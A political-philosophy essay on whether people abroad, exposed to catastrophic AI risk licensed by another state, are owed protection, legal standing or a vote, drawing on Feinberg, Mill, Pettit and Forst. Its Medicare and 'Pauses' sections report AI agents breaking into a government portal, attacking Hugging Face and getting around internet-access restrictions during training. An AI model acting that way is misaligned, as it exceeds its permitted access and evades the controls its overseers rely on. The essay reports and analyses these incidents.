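No AI company could pay $1 million for each of ten million deaths. In *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026), Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If a court could sell the whole company for that amount and give the victims everything, they would receive $140,000 for each death, 14 per cent of what they were owed. In practice the sale would raise far less, because the valuation depends on the profits that investors expect, and few people would invest in a company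 whose product had just killed ten million people. The $30 billion in cash that OpenAI hoped to raise comes to $3,000 for each death.

Norland's government could promise to cover the rest. But if its 30 million people each produce $60,000 a year, $10 trillion is about five and a half years of the country's output.

Insurance would not solve the problem either. With a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe each year, the expected cost is $10 billion a year. If the company paid that amount into a fund, then ignoring interest, the fund would hold $300 billion after thirty years, or 3 per cent of the $10 trillion bill, and would take about a thousand years to cover all of it. A motor insurer can pay for this year's crashes because most of its customers did not crash, but Merrow's losses would all arrive together.

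A company also has less reason to be careful because its losses are limited. The danger costs Merrow an expected $10 billion a year. A company worth $1.4 trillion can lose no more than its full value, so its own expected loss is $1.4 billion a year. If it cared only about money, it would refuse to spend $2 billion a year on a safeguard that removed the danger completely, even though it would be worth five times its cost.

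The other difficulty is that the victims would be dead. A court can usually award compensation to their families instead, but if everyone in Merrow died, most of them would have no surviving heirs. Saunders thought a state should either avoid burdening outsiders or compensate them, but for this danger only the first option is left.

Paying people each year for being exposed, as Nozick suggested, would avoid both the insolvency and the missing heirs. But somebody has to set the price, and people in Merrow who would refuse any price would be paid anyway. Annual payments also make sense only if the danger is small enough for it to be permissible for Norland to impose it.

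### One limit, two verdicts

HSE's limit for members of the public is a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000. This limit is useful only to someone who knows the size of the risk, and informed people disagree widely about how large the risk from AI is.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting near-term events, estimated various risks to humanity. Its report, *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), gives the median chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 as 3 per cent among the specialists and 0.38 per cent among the superforecasters. The participants exchanged arguments for months, but the gap hardly narrowed. In a larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), AI researchers gave a median chance of 5 per cent for extinction or a similarly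 severe and permanent loss of human power, and more than a third of them gave at least 10 per cent.

If we spread the tournament's figures evenly over the 78 years to 2100, the specialists' estimate gives each person a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 2,600, nearly four times HSE's limit. The superforecasters' estimate gives about 1 in 20,000, half the limit. Under the same rule, a regulator who trusted the specialists would have to stop the development of advanced AI, while one who trusted the superforecasters could let it continue with suitable precautions.

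These calculations are rough. The risk would probably vary from year to year, and the figures leave out catastrophes that most people would survive. The forecasts also predate the AI systems of 2026, and newer forecasts might be higher or lower. But the estimates would have to agree much more closely before a regulator could use the limit to decide whether protection is adequate.

Any limit also has to be defined as applying to each licence, each country or the total risk a person faces. Suppose Norland grants ten licences, each of which exposes people in Merrow to a yearly risk of 1 in 20,000. Each licence is well within the limit, but together they expose each person to a yearly risk of about 1 in 2,000. If five countries did the same, none of them would have broken the rule, but each person would face a yearly risk of about 1 in 400.

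### A strict duty or a flexible one

Supporters of the protection view could respond by making the duty very strict. Norland would have to refuse any licence that might lead to a catastrophe abroad, unless it could show that the danger was negligible. Nobody can show this at present, so Norland would have to refuse all such licences. This would protect Merrow's people better than a joint vote, which they could lose.

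This makes the view much less modest than it seemed. Its supporters usually defend a people's right to govern itself, but a strict duty would take the decision away from Norland altogether. Norlanders who agree with the superforecasters would have to give up the technology because of an estimate they have reasonable grounds to reject. People in Merrow might object too, if the system could produce medicines they need. Some might accept the danger, but a strict duty would give them no way to say so.

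A more flexible duty would let Norland go ahead if it took proper care and the benefits justified the danger. Under the International Law Commission's articles, the host state decides whether they do. Norland would therefore judge whether Merrow's exposure was acceptable while collecting taxes from the company, which conflicts with the long-held legal principle that nobody should be a judge in their own cause.

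This matters even if Norland is honest. Its ministers could appoint a sincere forecaster who puts the danger at 0.38 per cent, when another, equally sincere, would have said 3 per cent. When experts differ by a factor of eight, a government that wants to grant the licence can usually find one whose estimate supports doing so. A government that feared the technology could likewise find one whose estimate supports refusal, but Norland has more to gain by approving.

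The protection view therefore seems to face a dilemma. A strict duty overrides Norland's self-government more thoroughly than a shared vote would, but a flexible one leaves exposed people dependent on the judgement of the government that endangers them.

### Could impartial experts decide?

The obvious solution is to give the judgement to a body with no stake in the licence, such as the kind of international commission Stilz favours. It could inspect the company's tests, hear both governments and publish its findings. This would be much better than letting Norland decide alone. Experts are also better able than voters to find out whether a safeguard works or whether someone could steal the model.

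They are in a weaker position on the size of the danger, because the experts themselves disagree about it. A commission could appoint specialists and superforecasters and take the middle of their estimates, but the result would depend on how many of each it appointed. Norland and Merrow would both know this, so they would fight over the appointments.

The commission would also have to decide how much danger is too much, and expertise cannot settle that. Even HSE's criterion for large accidents goes back to a decision by British ministers about the installations at Canvey Island. Those ministers answered to a parliament that the island's residents had helped elect. An international commission could adopt the same criterion, but nobody in Merrow had any part in choosing it.

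Valentini's *Who Should Decide?* suggests a different reply. She argues that people's rights are at least partly independent of what any group decides about them. If a stranger insists on entering her flat, she or the police may keep him out by force, and it would be absurd to say this is justified only if he took part in her decision. Collective decisions are valid only if they respect such rights. By the same reasoning, if people in Merrow have a right not to face an unjustified danger, Norland must respect it whether or not anyone has voted.

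Valentini also doubts that having a vote is enough to bind people to the result. Suppose a neighbourhood holds a referendum on an expensive plan to beautify its streets. A resident who doesn't care about the streets could vote but stays at home, and the plan passes. She thinks the chance to vote does not oblige him to pay. If she is right, Norland could not answer Merrow's complaint just by giving it a vote.

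Her reply works well when everyone knows what the right requires. Nobody seriously disputes who may enter her flat. But Norland and Merrow could agree that Merrow has a right against unjustified danger and still disagree about whether this licence violates it.

### Disagreement about rights

The New Zealand legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron bases much of his defence of democracy on disagreement of this kind. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), he argues that people who think carefully and in good faith still reach different conclusions about what rights they have. They need a common decision, and a theory of rights can't provide one because they disagree about the theory too. Waldron thinks a majority vote treats them fairly because it gives each person's opinion the same weight.

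He therefore opposes letting unelected judges strike down laws in the name of rights. One of his arguments is that judges also disagree, and settle their disagreements by voting. A court that splits five to four decides a question about rights by majority, as a parliament does, but with far fewer voters. If a commission of experts splits over Norland's licence, it will have to vote too, and someone in Merrow could ask why only the commissioners' votes should count.

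Thomas Christiano, an American political philosopher, observes in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that people's ideas about justice tend to be biased towards their own interests and the kind of life they know, mostly without their noticing. If only some people decide, their mistakes will tend to favour them, so each person has an interest in an equal say. Norlanders who sincerely find the licence fair may be making this kind of mistake. Their elections won't correct it, because the people who would point it out can't vote in them.

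Valentini considers a domestic version of the argument from disagreement, which holds that when the state uses force to uphold a contested right, everyone subject to that force should help decide what the right is. She replies that it is unclear why force should be special, since being affected by a decision can also damage a person's freedom, sometimes drastically, by removing her options. But if the argument covers everyone affected, she thinks it fails, because rejected suitors are affected by a woman's choice of husband and still have no claim to a vote on it.

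This answer is less convincing in Merrow's case. The suitors have no say because everyone agrees that the woman may refuse them. That explanation doesn't apply when the right itself is in dispute. If disagreement about rights gives people subject to force a claim to take part, Valentini's comparison between force and other serious effects suggests that people exposed to death may have one too. She uses the comparison to weaken the case for participation, but a supporter of Merrow could use it to extend that case to people across the border.

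Her other answer is stronger. She doubts that an outvoted minority keeps its autonomy just because it took part. Participation more plausibly expresses people's equal status and gives them a sense that the decision is theirs. These values are important, but so are stability and the protection of basic rights, which sometimes favour a different procedure. People in Merrow who had lost a joint vote would have good reason to agree with her.

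Waldron and Christiano were also thinking mainly of people who already share a society. Christiano limits his argument to people who live in a "common world", where nearly all their basic interests are interconnected and they have roughly equal stakes. He doubts that the whole world is like this. A Norlander and someone in Merrow share a very large interest in one licence but have separate schools, taxes and courts. His argument therefore gives little support to merging their electorates, although his point about bias applies fully to Norland.

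Goodin suggests in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that a standing procedure with settled rules is more efficient when disputes keep recurring, much as a firm that needs a worker every day hires her permanently instead of looking for a labourer each morning. People who rarely deal with each other can negotiate each dispute as it arises. Although the catastrophe could happen only once, disputes about it would recur because Norland would have to decide again whenever the company built a more capable model. Goodin also says that people with an interest in what others do can take account of one another's preferences without necessarily holding a vote.

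The argument from disagreement shows that Norland's answer has no special authority over Merrow's people, and that people on both sides have reason to want a procedure they can share. It does not show that Merrow's people must vote in Norland. The argument is stronger when the harm could be irreversible. If a parliament is wrong about free speech or taxes, the people who lost can persuade their neighbours and change the law a few years later, but there may be nobody left in Merrow to reopen the question if Norland is wrong about the licence.

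### The Medicare case

In 2026 Australia had to rely on a foreign company's own account of a danger. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal run by Medicare, the public health insurer. The agent was researching medical spending for an internal test and had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next, using emails and text messages that the government later released to parliament.

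OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. On 10 September the company emailed a public address for reporting security weaknesses. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, noticed the email the next afternoon. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September, three months after the agent got in.

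Eighty-three days passed between the access and the email. OpenAI took up to 54 days to learn of the incident, then at least 29 more to tell Australia. The company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained about the delay and the use of a public mailbox.

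The damage was small. The agent saw non-public statistics and file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patients' records. Albanese called the direct consequences minor. But Australia's own defences did not detect the breach. *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, in Information Age, reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

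Kwon apologised at the hearing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, had declined to appear. Kwon said the company had learned to inform people even when its information was incomplete. It had also begun to monitor training in real time, and told the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes him saying that the company had been trying to find a standard for its "voluntary actions". Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says that OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic told the parliament they would welcome a law on reporting, and acknowledged that for now the decision to report was theirs.

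On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for a regulator that could penalise companies that break safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly. The review also suggested making it a crime for a developer to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by its model. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. It has not published the full review, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

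Whether OpenAI broke existing Australian law is unsettled. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police had not begun investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime.

Supporters of the protection view can take some encouragement from this. Australians had no vote in the United States, yet they received an apology, better safeguards and the prospect of a new law. But Australia is a rich country where OpenAI wants to do business, and its parliament could get a senior executive to fly across the Pacific. A poorer country might not have received a reply. Australians also received this help after the event, which was possible only because so little damage had been done.

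The case also shows that protecting a government's interests is different from keeping its people informed. On 18 September the head of security at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. He may have had good reasons, since his team was still checking its systems. Even so, if Norland had told only Merrow's ministers about a danger, people in Merrow might have remained unaware of it.

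### Pauses that the companies chose

OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped some of their work in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then suspended some of the training that prepares its newest models for release. That suspension lasted two weeks, but *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

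A longer interruption followed in September, when an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October.

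These decisions probably made people safer, and they slowed the companies down in a very competitive industry. But under the protection view, people have claim-rights. OpenAI judged for itself when its safeguards were good enough, and nobody in Australia or Merrow could have demanded the pauses or stopped the work from resuming.

OpenAI had recorded the Medicare incident by 12 August. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August and emailed the Australian government on 10 September. There is no evidence that this run involved the agent that entered the portal. But OpenAI judged it safe to proceed, and did so for almost two weeks while a government its agent had already harmed did not know about the incident.

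### When harm cannot be avoided

Saunders says in *Defining the demos* that democracy does not require a larger franchise "unless injuries cannot be avoided". Whether that exception applies here depends largely on what makes an injury avoidable.

On this reading, the exception does not apply because Norland can avoid endangering Merrow by refusing the licence. Merrow's people are therefore entitled to a refusal, not a vote. This is again the strict duty, which counts exposure to the danger, as well as death, as an injury.

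Norland may answer that refusing would change little, because another country would build the system instead. Norland could still avoid contributing to the harm, and a man who joins a gang of thieves can't defend himself by saying that they would have found someone else. But if five countries could each build the system, they can avoid the injury to people in Merrow only if all five refrain. No single parliament can bring that about, which is a reason to have some body that can decide for all five.

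Some of the danger may already be unavoidable in a stronger sense, because it comes from models whose weights are public. Governments can then only decide how to distribute the remaining danger, for example by choosing whose hospitals get the first defences against an engineered disease, or which countries get early access to tools that repair vulnerable software. Saunders's exception fits these decisions much better than it fits a new licence, because no option would leave all outsiders unharmed.

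The exception is also a problem for anyone who defends the flexible duty on practical grounds. People often say that the world cannot stop developing AI, so everyone will have to live with some risk. If they mean that the benefits are worth the risk, they still have to justify those benefits to each exposed person. But they may mean that nobody can prevent the danger, and then they have accepted the condition under which Saunders would let outsiders vote.

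## Does protection without a say leave people without standing?

Most of the doubts about the protection view so far concern ways Norland might fail. It might underestimate the danger, withhold a bad test result or favour its own taxpayers. Suppose instead that Norland is benevolent and competent, it grants only licences that it could justify to each person in Merrow, its safeguards work, and nobody in Merrow ever comes to harm. If people in Merrow still have a complaint, making them safer cannot resolve it.

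The complaint would have to be about their standing, the recognised position from which a person can demand something. A nurse in Merrow has moral standing if Norland owes her a duty and she may rightly complain when Norland breaks it. She has legal standing if she can take that complaint to a court, and political standing if she shares in the decision. A person can have one kind of standing without another. For example, a tourist who breaks her leg on a badly kept pavement in Norland can blame the city and sue it, but she can't vote for its council.

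Under the protection view, the nurse has moral standing because Norland owes her protection and reasons. She can also have legal standing, which the Nordic countries give each other's residents in pollution cases. She does not have political standing, at least not in the form of a vote.

### Making a claim instead of asking a favour

The philosopher Joel Feinberg (1970), in *The Nature and Value of Rights*, gives the protection view its best defence, although he was not writing about votes or borders. He imagines Nowheresville, whose people are kinder than we are but have no rights. They have duties because the law or their conscience requires certain acts, but they don't owe those acts to one another. Motorists stop at red lights because the law says so. When two of them collide, neither can complain to the other, whoever was at fault. Servants are glad of a reward for good work and don't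 protest if none comes.

Feinberg then adds promises and contracts to Nowheresville, but people there owe every obligation to a sovereign or to God. Someone who breaks a promise wrongs the sovereign or God, not the person he made it to. Feinberg compares this to a small boy who has kicked his brother. The boy will happily apologize to his father but resents having to apologize to his brother, because that would admit that his brother is someone he can wrong.

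A benevolent Norland could treat Merrow in much the same way. Its constitution might forbid parliament to endanger foreigners, and Norlanders might be proud of the rule, but only they could complain if parliament broke it. Norland would then have a duty not to endanger the nurse, but it would owe that duty to its own citizens. The no-harm rule in international law is a little better for her, but if Norland broke it, the wronged party would be Merrow's government. Her government is then in the father's position and she is in the brother's. Under either arrangement she could be perfectly safe and still be unable to complain on her own behalf.

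Feinberg argues that Nowheresville lacks the activity of claiming. Any bystander can claim that an umbrella is yours, but only you or someone acting for you can claim the umbrella itself. A person with a right can insist on it, complain when someone infringes it, or decide to let the matter go. Feinberg thinks being able to make claims lets people look others in the eye and feel like anyone's equal. Feinberg's later essay *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations* defines a right as a claim to something and against someone, which legal rules or moral principles require others to recognise.

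The protection view can therefore answer the charge that it treats outsiders as objects of charity. If Norland owes its duties to the nurse herself, she is not asking for a favour when she demands that it keep them. She also doesn't need to have helped write the rules. The tourist with the broken leg had no part in making Norland's negligence law, and that doesn't weaken her claim.

Feinberg's account also helps with the European Court of Human Rights' worry in *Duarte Agostinho* that states might owe duties to people almost anywhere. He accepts that a general right against interference gives each of us duties to hundreds of millions of people, but he sees nothing strange in this because we can discharge them all at once by minding our own business. Norland could likewise refuse the licence and so discharge its duty not to endanger anyone. But if it grants the licence, it must also inspect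 the company, inform people abroad and compensate them, all of which require it to act.

However, Feinberg asks for more than some supporters of the protection view want to give. He says a right would be very imperfect if its holder had no way to claim it. He also thinks a person with a plausible but unproven case has a claim to a fair hearing, even if she loses. The nurse's case against a licence would nearly always be of this kind, because nobody can prove how large the danger is. Supporters of the protection view disagree about whether Norland owes Merrow a hearing, but anyone who relies on Feinberg should say it does.

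So the nurse has a complaint if Norland only behaves well, even perfectly. Norland can remove that complaint without giving her a vote, by accepting that it owes its duties to her and giving her somewhere to press her claims.

### The good despot

The best-known argument that protection is not enough comes from the English philosopher John Stuart Mill's 1861 book on representative government. *Selections from Considerations on Representative Government* holds that a person's rights and interests are secure only when that person is able and habitually ready to stand up for them.

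This is a claim about what usually happens, and perfect protection assumes that it doesn't happen here. In Mill's day, people often said that despotism would be the best form of government if the despot were good. Mill grants for the sake of argument that such a ruler might govern well, but points out that this is a large concession, because the ruler would have to be "not merely a good monarch, but an all-seeing one". Norland's ministers would similarly have to know which of Merrow's hospitals have backup generators and how long a warning takes to reach its fishing villages, which people in Merrow already know. This is a strong reason not to expect perfect protection from any real government, but it doesn't show what would be wrong with perfect protection if we had it.

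Mill next argues that people become passive when somebody else manages their common affairs, because few of us will think hard about matters we can't influence. He has in mind a despot who decides everything, whereas Merrow's people run their own schools, courts and taxes. But a narrower version of his argument still seems plausible. A student in Merrow has little reason to spend years learning how to test AI systems if nobody who decides about them will ever ask her opinion. After a generation, Merrow might have no one able to tell whether Norland was still protecting it.

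This argument favours giving people in Merrow a real role, though not necessarily a vote. The student would have a reason to learn about AI if a court or a safety commission would consider her evidence, whereas most voters can vote on the subject without learning anything about it.

Mill also imagines a despot who allows a free press, local self-government and elected councils while keeping final authority for himself. His subjects might have a great deal of freedom, but they would always know that they held it "on sufferance", because he could take it back. This complaint holds even if he never does, and it applies fully to a benevolent Norland.

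### Living with a doorkeeper

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit built a theory of freedom on the complaint that Mill makes in passing. In an interview with Persuasion, an online magazine, he traces the idea to the Romans, who thought being free meant having no boss. Their standard example of an unfree person was the slave of a kind master. Pettit calls the slave's condition domination, which means being exposed to someone else's power to interfere at will, whether or not that person uses it.

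Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, explains the difference with an image from Isaiah Berlin. Berlin compared a person's options to doors and thought she was free if nobody had closed any of them. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who could close any door whenever he liked. If he is in a good mood, she can walk through all of them, but only because he lets her. Even if Norland protects the nurse perfectly, it is in the doorkeeper's position. It keeps her safe because it chooses to, and she couldn't stop it if it chose otherwise. OpenAI's warnings to Australia in 2026 were similar, since the company could decide for itself whether to give them.

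A catastrophe does not fit easily into this theory. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, says that one agent interferes with another's choice by removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Death removes every option a person has. But Pettit counts an act as interference only if the agent does it knowingly. If Norland's AI system escapes because of an unnoticed flaw, it may kill the nurse without anyone having decided to interfere with her. On this theory, the accident would destroy her capacity to choose, as an earthquake might, without putting her under anyone's control.

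The licence fits better, because Norland's parliament grants it knowingly. Pettit holds that making an option more likely to have some bad consequence is a way of replacing it. Norland makes every option in Merrow slightly more dangerous, which is similar to a government taxing everything you might do. Such a government could hardly say that it had left your choices alone, and nor could Norland, even though the nurse faces the same chance of death whether she stays at home or goes to work.

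In Pettit's sense, an agent has the power to interfere only if it also knows that it can. So a government that has tested its AI system and knows it could kill people abroad dominates those people if it is free to release the system at will, but a government that never bothered to test the same system does not. Yet the second government surely treats them worse. It wrongs them by carelessly imposing a risk, so exposed people must have grounds for complaint other than domination.

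Pettit's main opponent in the 2026 paper is the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who objects that everyone would always be dominated by everyone else, since any large enough group of people could get together and overpower you. Pettit replies by distinguishing an agent who has power over you now from the mere possibility of such an agent appearing. For Merrow, this means that the few states hosting frontier developers may dominate it today, but a country without an AI industry doesn't, even if it might acquire one in ten years.

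On Pettit's view, the nurse has a reason to object to Norland's power over her even if Norland is certain never to misuse it. He argues that having power over someone is an actual fact about two parties, however unlikely the power's use may be. His example is an employer who could fire you for speaking out at election time but lets you say what you like. This argument may not persuade someone who cares only about what happens to people, but power can also affect behaviour when nobody uses it. Merrow's government might hesitate to criticise Norland in a trade dispute, even if Norland had never threatened anything.

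### Rights that the host cannot take back

A supporter of the protection view can reasonably reply that if the nurse has rights that a court will enforce, Norland cannot endanger her as it pleases. It has to satisfy the court, so her safety no longer depends on its goodwill.

Pettit agrees that law provides most of citizens' protection against one another. Criminal law forbids people to attack each other, tort law lets victims sue, and workers and consumers get special rights against stronger parties. Pettit thinks this protection is enough, even if incomplete, when people can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. He calls this the eyeball test. Feinberg used nearly the same image in 1970, but he thought holding rights let people look others in the eye, whereas Pettit also asks whether those rights make them secure.

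Enforceable rights may count as a kind of say. In *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024), Mark Warren defends a version of the all-affected principle and lists legal standing among the ways to give people democratic influence, along with public argument, protest and representation by advocacy groups. On his account, letting the nurse challenge the licence in court already gives her part of what the principle requires.

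But whoever makes the law can change it. Pettit asks who will guard people against their guardian, since any state strong enough to protect people is probably strong enough to dominate them. If Norland's parliament created the nurse's right to sue by a simple majority, it can repeal that right the same way. She would then hold her right only by permission, as Mill's subjects hold their free press.

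Pettit's solution has three parts. The first is what he calls disciplinary control, which limits officials through the rule of law, checks and balances and entrenched rights. The second is contestatory control, which lets people find out what the government does and challenge it in the courts, in the media and on the streets. The third is control through elections. He adds that no group should be able to amend these arrangements to shut out another.

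People in Merrow could have much of the first two without voting in Norland. A treaty might give the nurse a right to see the safety evidence and contest the licence before judges whom Norland did not choose alone. To protect her from domination, the treaty would also have to prevent Norland from quietly abandoning it when a particular licence became attractive. If Norland alone wrote and revised the treaty, it would have the same power over the treaty that it had over the licence. Merrow therefore needs a part in making the rules under which Norland protects it, which is more than the protection view usually offers but less than a vote on the licence.

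A second test of Pettit's shows what the nurse would gain. Every law disappoints somebody, so he asks whether those people can put their disappointment down to tough luck, or have to suspect that the people in charge were hostile or indifferent to them. Suppose the judges hear the nurse's case under rules that both countries accepted, and the licence stands. She may be angry, but she has seen that her side could have won. If a benevolent Norland had reached the same decision alone, she would have to take Norland's word that her side could have won.

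Pettit designed both tests for fellow citizens, and he thinks citizens do need elections, partly for practical reasons. Elections remind people of their power and prompt them to see officials as their servants, and anyone who sincerely takes part in them has to defend free speech and free association. Norland's elections already give Norlanders a reason to defend those freedoms. But they don't lead people in Merrow to see Norland's officials as their servants, and giving people in Merrow a vote might.

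### A quarter of the votes

A vote might not free the nurse from Norland's power. Stilz argued against a global democracy on the grounds that one vote among seven billion controls nothing. In an electorate of only Norland and Merrow, the nurse would have one vote among 40 million if everyone voted, and that would not control anything either.

The calculation changes if we consider everyone in Merrow together. Norland alone can approve the licence with just over 15 million votes. In a joint vote, if all ten million people in Merrow opposed it, approval would take just over 20 million votes, so more than two thirds of Norlanders would have to support it. Merrow could then block any licence on which Norland was fairly evenly divided, but not one that nearly all Norlanders wanted. Stilz is right that the nurse would gain no personal control, but the nurse would belong to a group with considerable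 influence.

Warren discusses the same worry about shrinking shares. He suggests that separate bodies could deal with separate issues, such as trade or migration, and each could include the people whose essential interests were at stake. This keeps a body small when its issue concerns only a few places. It helps less with a danger to the whole world, because the body dealing with that danger would have to include everyone.

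Even in a joint vote, 20 million determined Norlanders could impose the danger on Merrow whenever they liked. A vote would reduce Norland's power but not remove it. A court that could stop an unjustified licence would protect people in Merrow however few they were. If the complaint is domination, an enforceable right that Norland can't repeal is the better remedy.

Stilz's account of self-government suggests a similar conclusion. A benevolent Norland that held hearings would be like her benevolent monarch, who listens to his subjects but leaves them powerless. But Stilz also describes another monarchy, whose people agree in free discussion that their ruler is especially wise, let him make the day-to-day decisions, and keep some way to change the constitution if they change their minds. She thinks these people govern themselves as fully as voters in a democracy.

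Neither monarch holds elections, but the second has his people's authority and can lose it, while the first may never have asked for it. Merrow never authorised Norland to decide how much danger Merrow's people should face, and it cannot withdraw that power. Stilz's account is about people and the institutions that govern them, so it applies to Merrow only by analogy. But the analogy suggests that the nurse would have less to complain about if Merrow's own parliament had agreed to leave such decisions to Norland for as long as parliament saw fit, because she would then have had her say at home.

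### Making someone else's decision

Sean Gray, who edited the 2024 collection on the all-affected principle with Archon Fung, argues in his chapter that people who object to being excluded may have two separate complaints. One is about domination. He imagines that the United States plans a law allowing heavy pollution to drift into Canada, then drops the plan. No Canadian breathes the pollution, but Gray thinks Canadians may still object that the United States can revive the plan whenever it likes.

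He calls the other complaint usurpation. It arises when someone else makes a decision that was yours to make, alone or with others, even if they decide well. His example is a technocrat who follows every rule and serves people's interests flawlessly. Those people would probably have let her decide if she had asked, but they can still object that she didn't ask.

Domination and usurpation call for different remedies. Gray thinks that domination comes in degrees and that rights short of a full vote can often address it. He doubts that anything except full and equal participation can answer a complaint about usurpation, particularly when people cannot leave. If a benevolent Norland usurps a decision that belongs to Merrow, neither protection, however strong, nor a court will be enough.

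Protection without a say probably doesn't leave people without standing, at least as Gray describes usurpation. He is concerned with people who are implicated in a decision because someone has acted in their name or taken on obligations for them. The International Monetary Fund may do this when it manages a country's budget, since the country's citizens then have to carry out the plan. Norland's licence places no obligations on people in Merrow, and Norland does not claim to speak for them. That would change if Norland accepted the danger "on behalf of humanity", or if Merrow had to help pay for the safeguards, as it might under the International Law Commission's articles.

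The narrower reading of Gray is more plausible, and on that reading Merrow's complaint is about domination. A broader reading would give the nurse a say in any question about her own risk of death, but then every motorist who drives past her without asking would also usurp a decision of hers.

The German philosopher Rainer Forst starts from the duty to give reasons, which the protection view already accepts. In *The Right to Justification* (2012), he argues that everyone has a basic right to a justification for the rules and institutions they live under. The reasons must be reciprocal, so people may not claim what they refuse to others or assume that others share their interests. The reasons must also be general, meaning that everyone affected could accept them.

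Forst would not be satisfied even if a perfectly wise Norland worked out such reasons privately and published them, because he thinks justification is something people do with each other. The nurse is an authority on whether a reason is good enough for her, and a government that only tells her its conclusions does not treat her as one. He therefore puts institutions in which people can demand and contest justifications ahead of any particular just outcome.

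This supports a procedure in which questions and answers matter more than voting. Norland would have to put its case to people in Merrow, respond to their objections and change its position when it had no answer. A vote alone wouldn't require any of that, since 20 million Norlanders could win it without giving a reason.

### Whose opinion counts

The last argument, from public equality, is that even a kind ruler wrongs people by denying them a vote. Stilz leaves it open but mentions three versions: exclusion marks people as inferior, fails to treat them as social equals, or fails to respect their judgement when people disagree.

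The first version is persuasive when a country denies the vote to its women or to an ethnic minority, because the exclusion singles them out from everyone around them. Norland does not single out the people of Merrow, since it denies a vote to every foreigner, just as Merrow denies one to Norlanders. Merrow would have more reason to be content with this symmetry if it could endanger Norland too, but the rule itself does not imply that Merrow's people are inferior.

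Kolodny defends a version of the second. According to Pettit, who rejects the view, Kolodny thinks that each of us has a claim not to be set beneath another person in a social hierarchy, and that such a hierarchy exists only between individual people who have genuine relationships with each other. On this view, a state can't be anyone's superior, and the nurse has probably never met a Norlander. Pettit adds that the stronger party can end this kind of inferiority by refusing to use or endorse its power. Kolodny's complaint would therefore not apply to a Norland that was modest as well as benevolent, although Norland would still dominate Merrow in Pettit's sense.

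The version about judgement is harder to dismiss. However fair and well informed Norland was, it could justify its licence to everyone in Merrow and still not persuade them all. When the licence comes before parliament, Norlanders' opinions about how much danger people in Merrow should bear will count, but those of people in Merrow will not. Even perfect protection would not change this. A court helps only a little, because it decides whether Norland has broken the rules, and people in Merrow may disagree about a risk that the rules allow.

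If equal respect for people's judgement requires an equal vote at home, it is hard to see why it would not also require one across a border on a question that concerns the lives of people in both countries. At most, this argument supports a vote on the danger the two countries share. Votes for Norland's parliament would also give Merrow's people power over Norland's schools and pensions, where they have no such claim to a say.

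It also leaves open whether equality means equality between people or between countries. If each of the 40 million people has one vote, Norland has three quarters of the votes. If the two countries have equal votes, each person in Merrow has three times the influence of a Norlander. Norlanders could complain about the second arrangement in the same words the nurse uses about the present one.

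## Which forms of say, from consultation to a vote, would serve exposed people?

The nurse in Merrow could influence Norland's licence without voting in Norland's elections. Norland might have to tell her about its plans and read her comments, or defend the plans before a commission that hears her objections. Her government might help to write the rules, or hold a veto. She and the Norlanders might vote on the licence together. Governments have tried most of these arrangements with reactors, factories and toxic waste. The arrangements differ in who can use them, what Norland must do in response, and whether they can stop the AI system from running.

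### Notice and comment

A state's duty to prevent harm across borders includes telling its neighbours about a hazardous project. For European states, the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's (UNECE) *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (2017) sets out how to do this. Governments adopted the treaty, known as the Espoo Convention, in 1991.

Suppose Norland plans a nuclear power station that is likely to do significant harm in Merrow. Under the convention, Norland must study the effects before it approves the plant and notify Merrow no later than it informs its own public. People in the parts of Merrow at risk can then send objections to the authority that will decide, and Norland must give them an opportunity equivalent to the one Norlanders get. The two governments discuss how to reduce the harm and may discuss not building the plant at all.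 Norland must take "due account" of all this and send Merrow its decision with the reasons. If important new information appears before work begins, Merrow can ask for talks about revising the decision.

This provides much of what the protection view requires, including disclosed reasons. But Norland could take due account of ten million objections and still reject them all.

The Aarhus Convention of 1998 is more useful to individuals. It gives the public the right to obtain environmental information, take part in decisions and go to court, and has 48 parties, according to Solicitors Journal's *UK defies Aarhus Convention compliance*. A person who thinks a government has broken the convention can complain to the convention's compliance committee without waiting for her own government to act.

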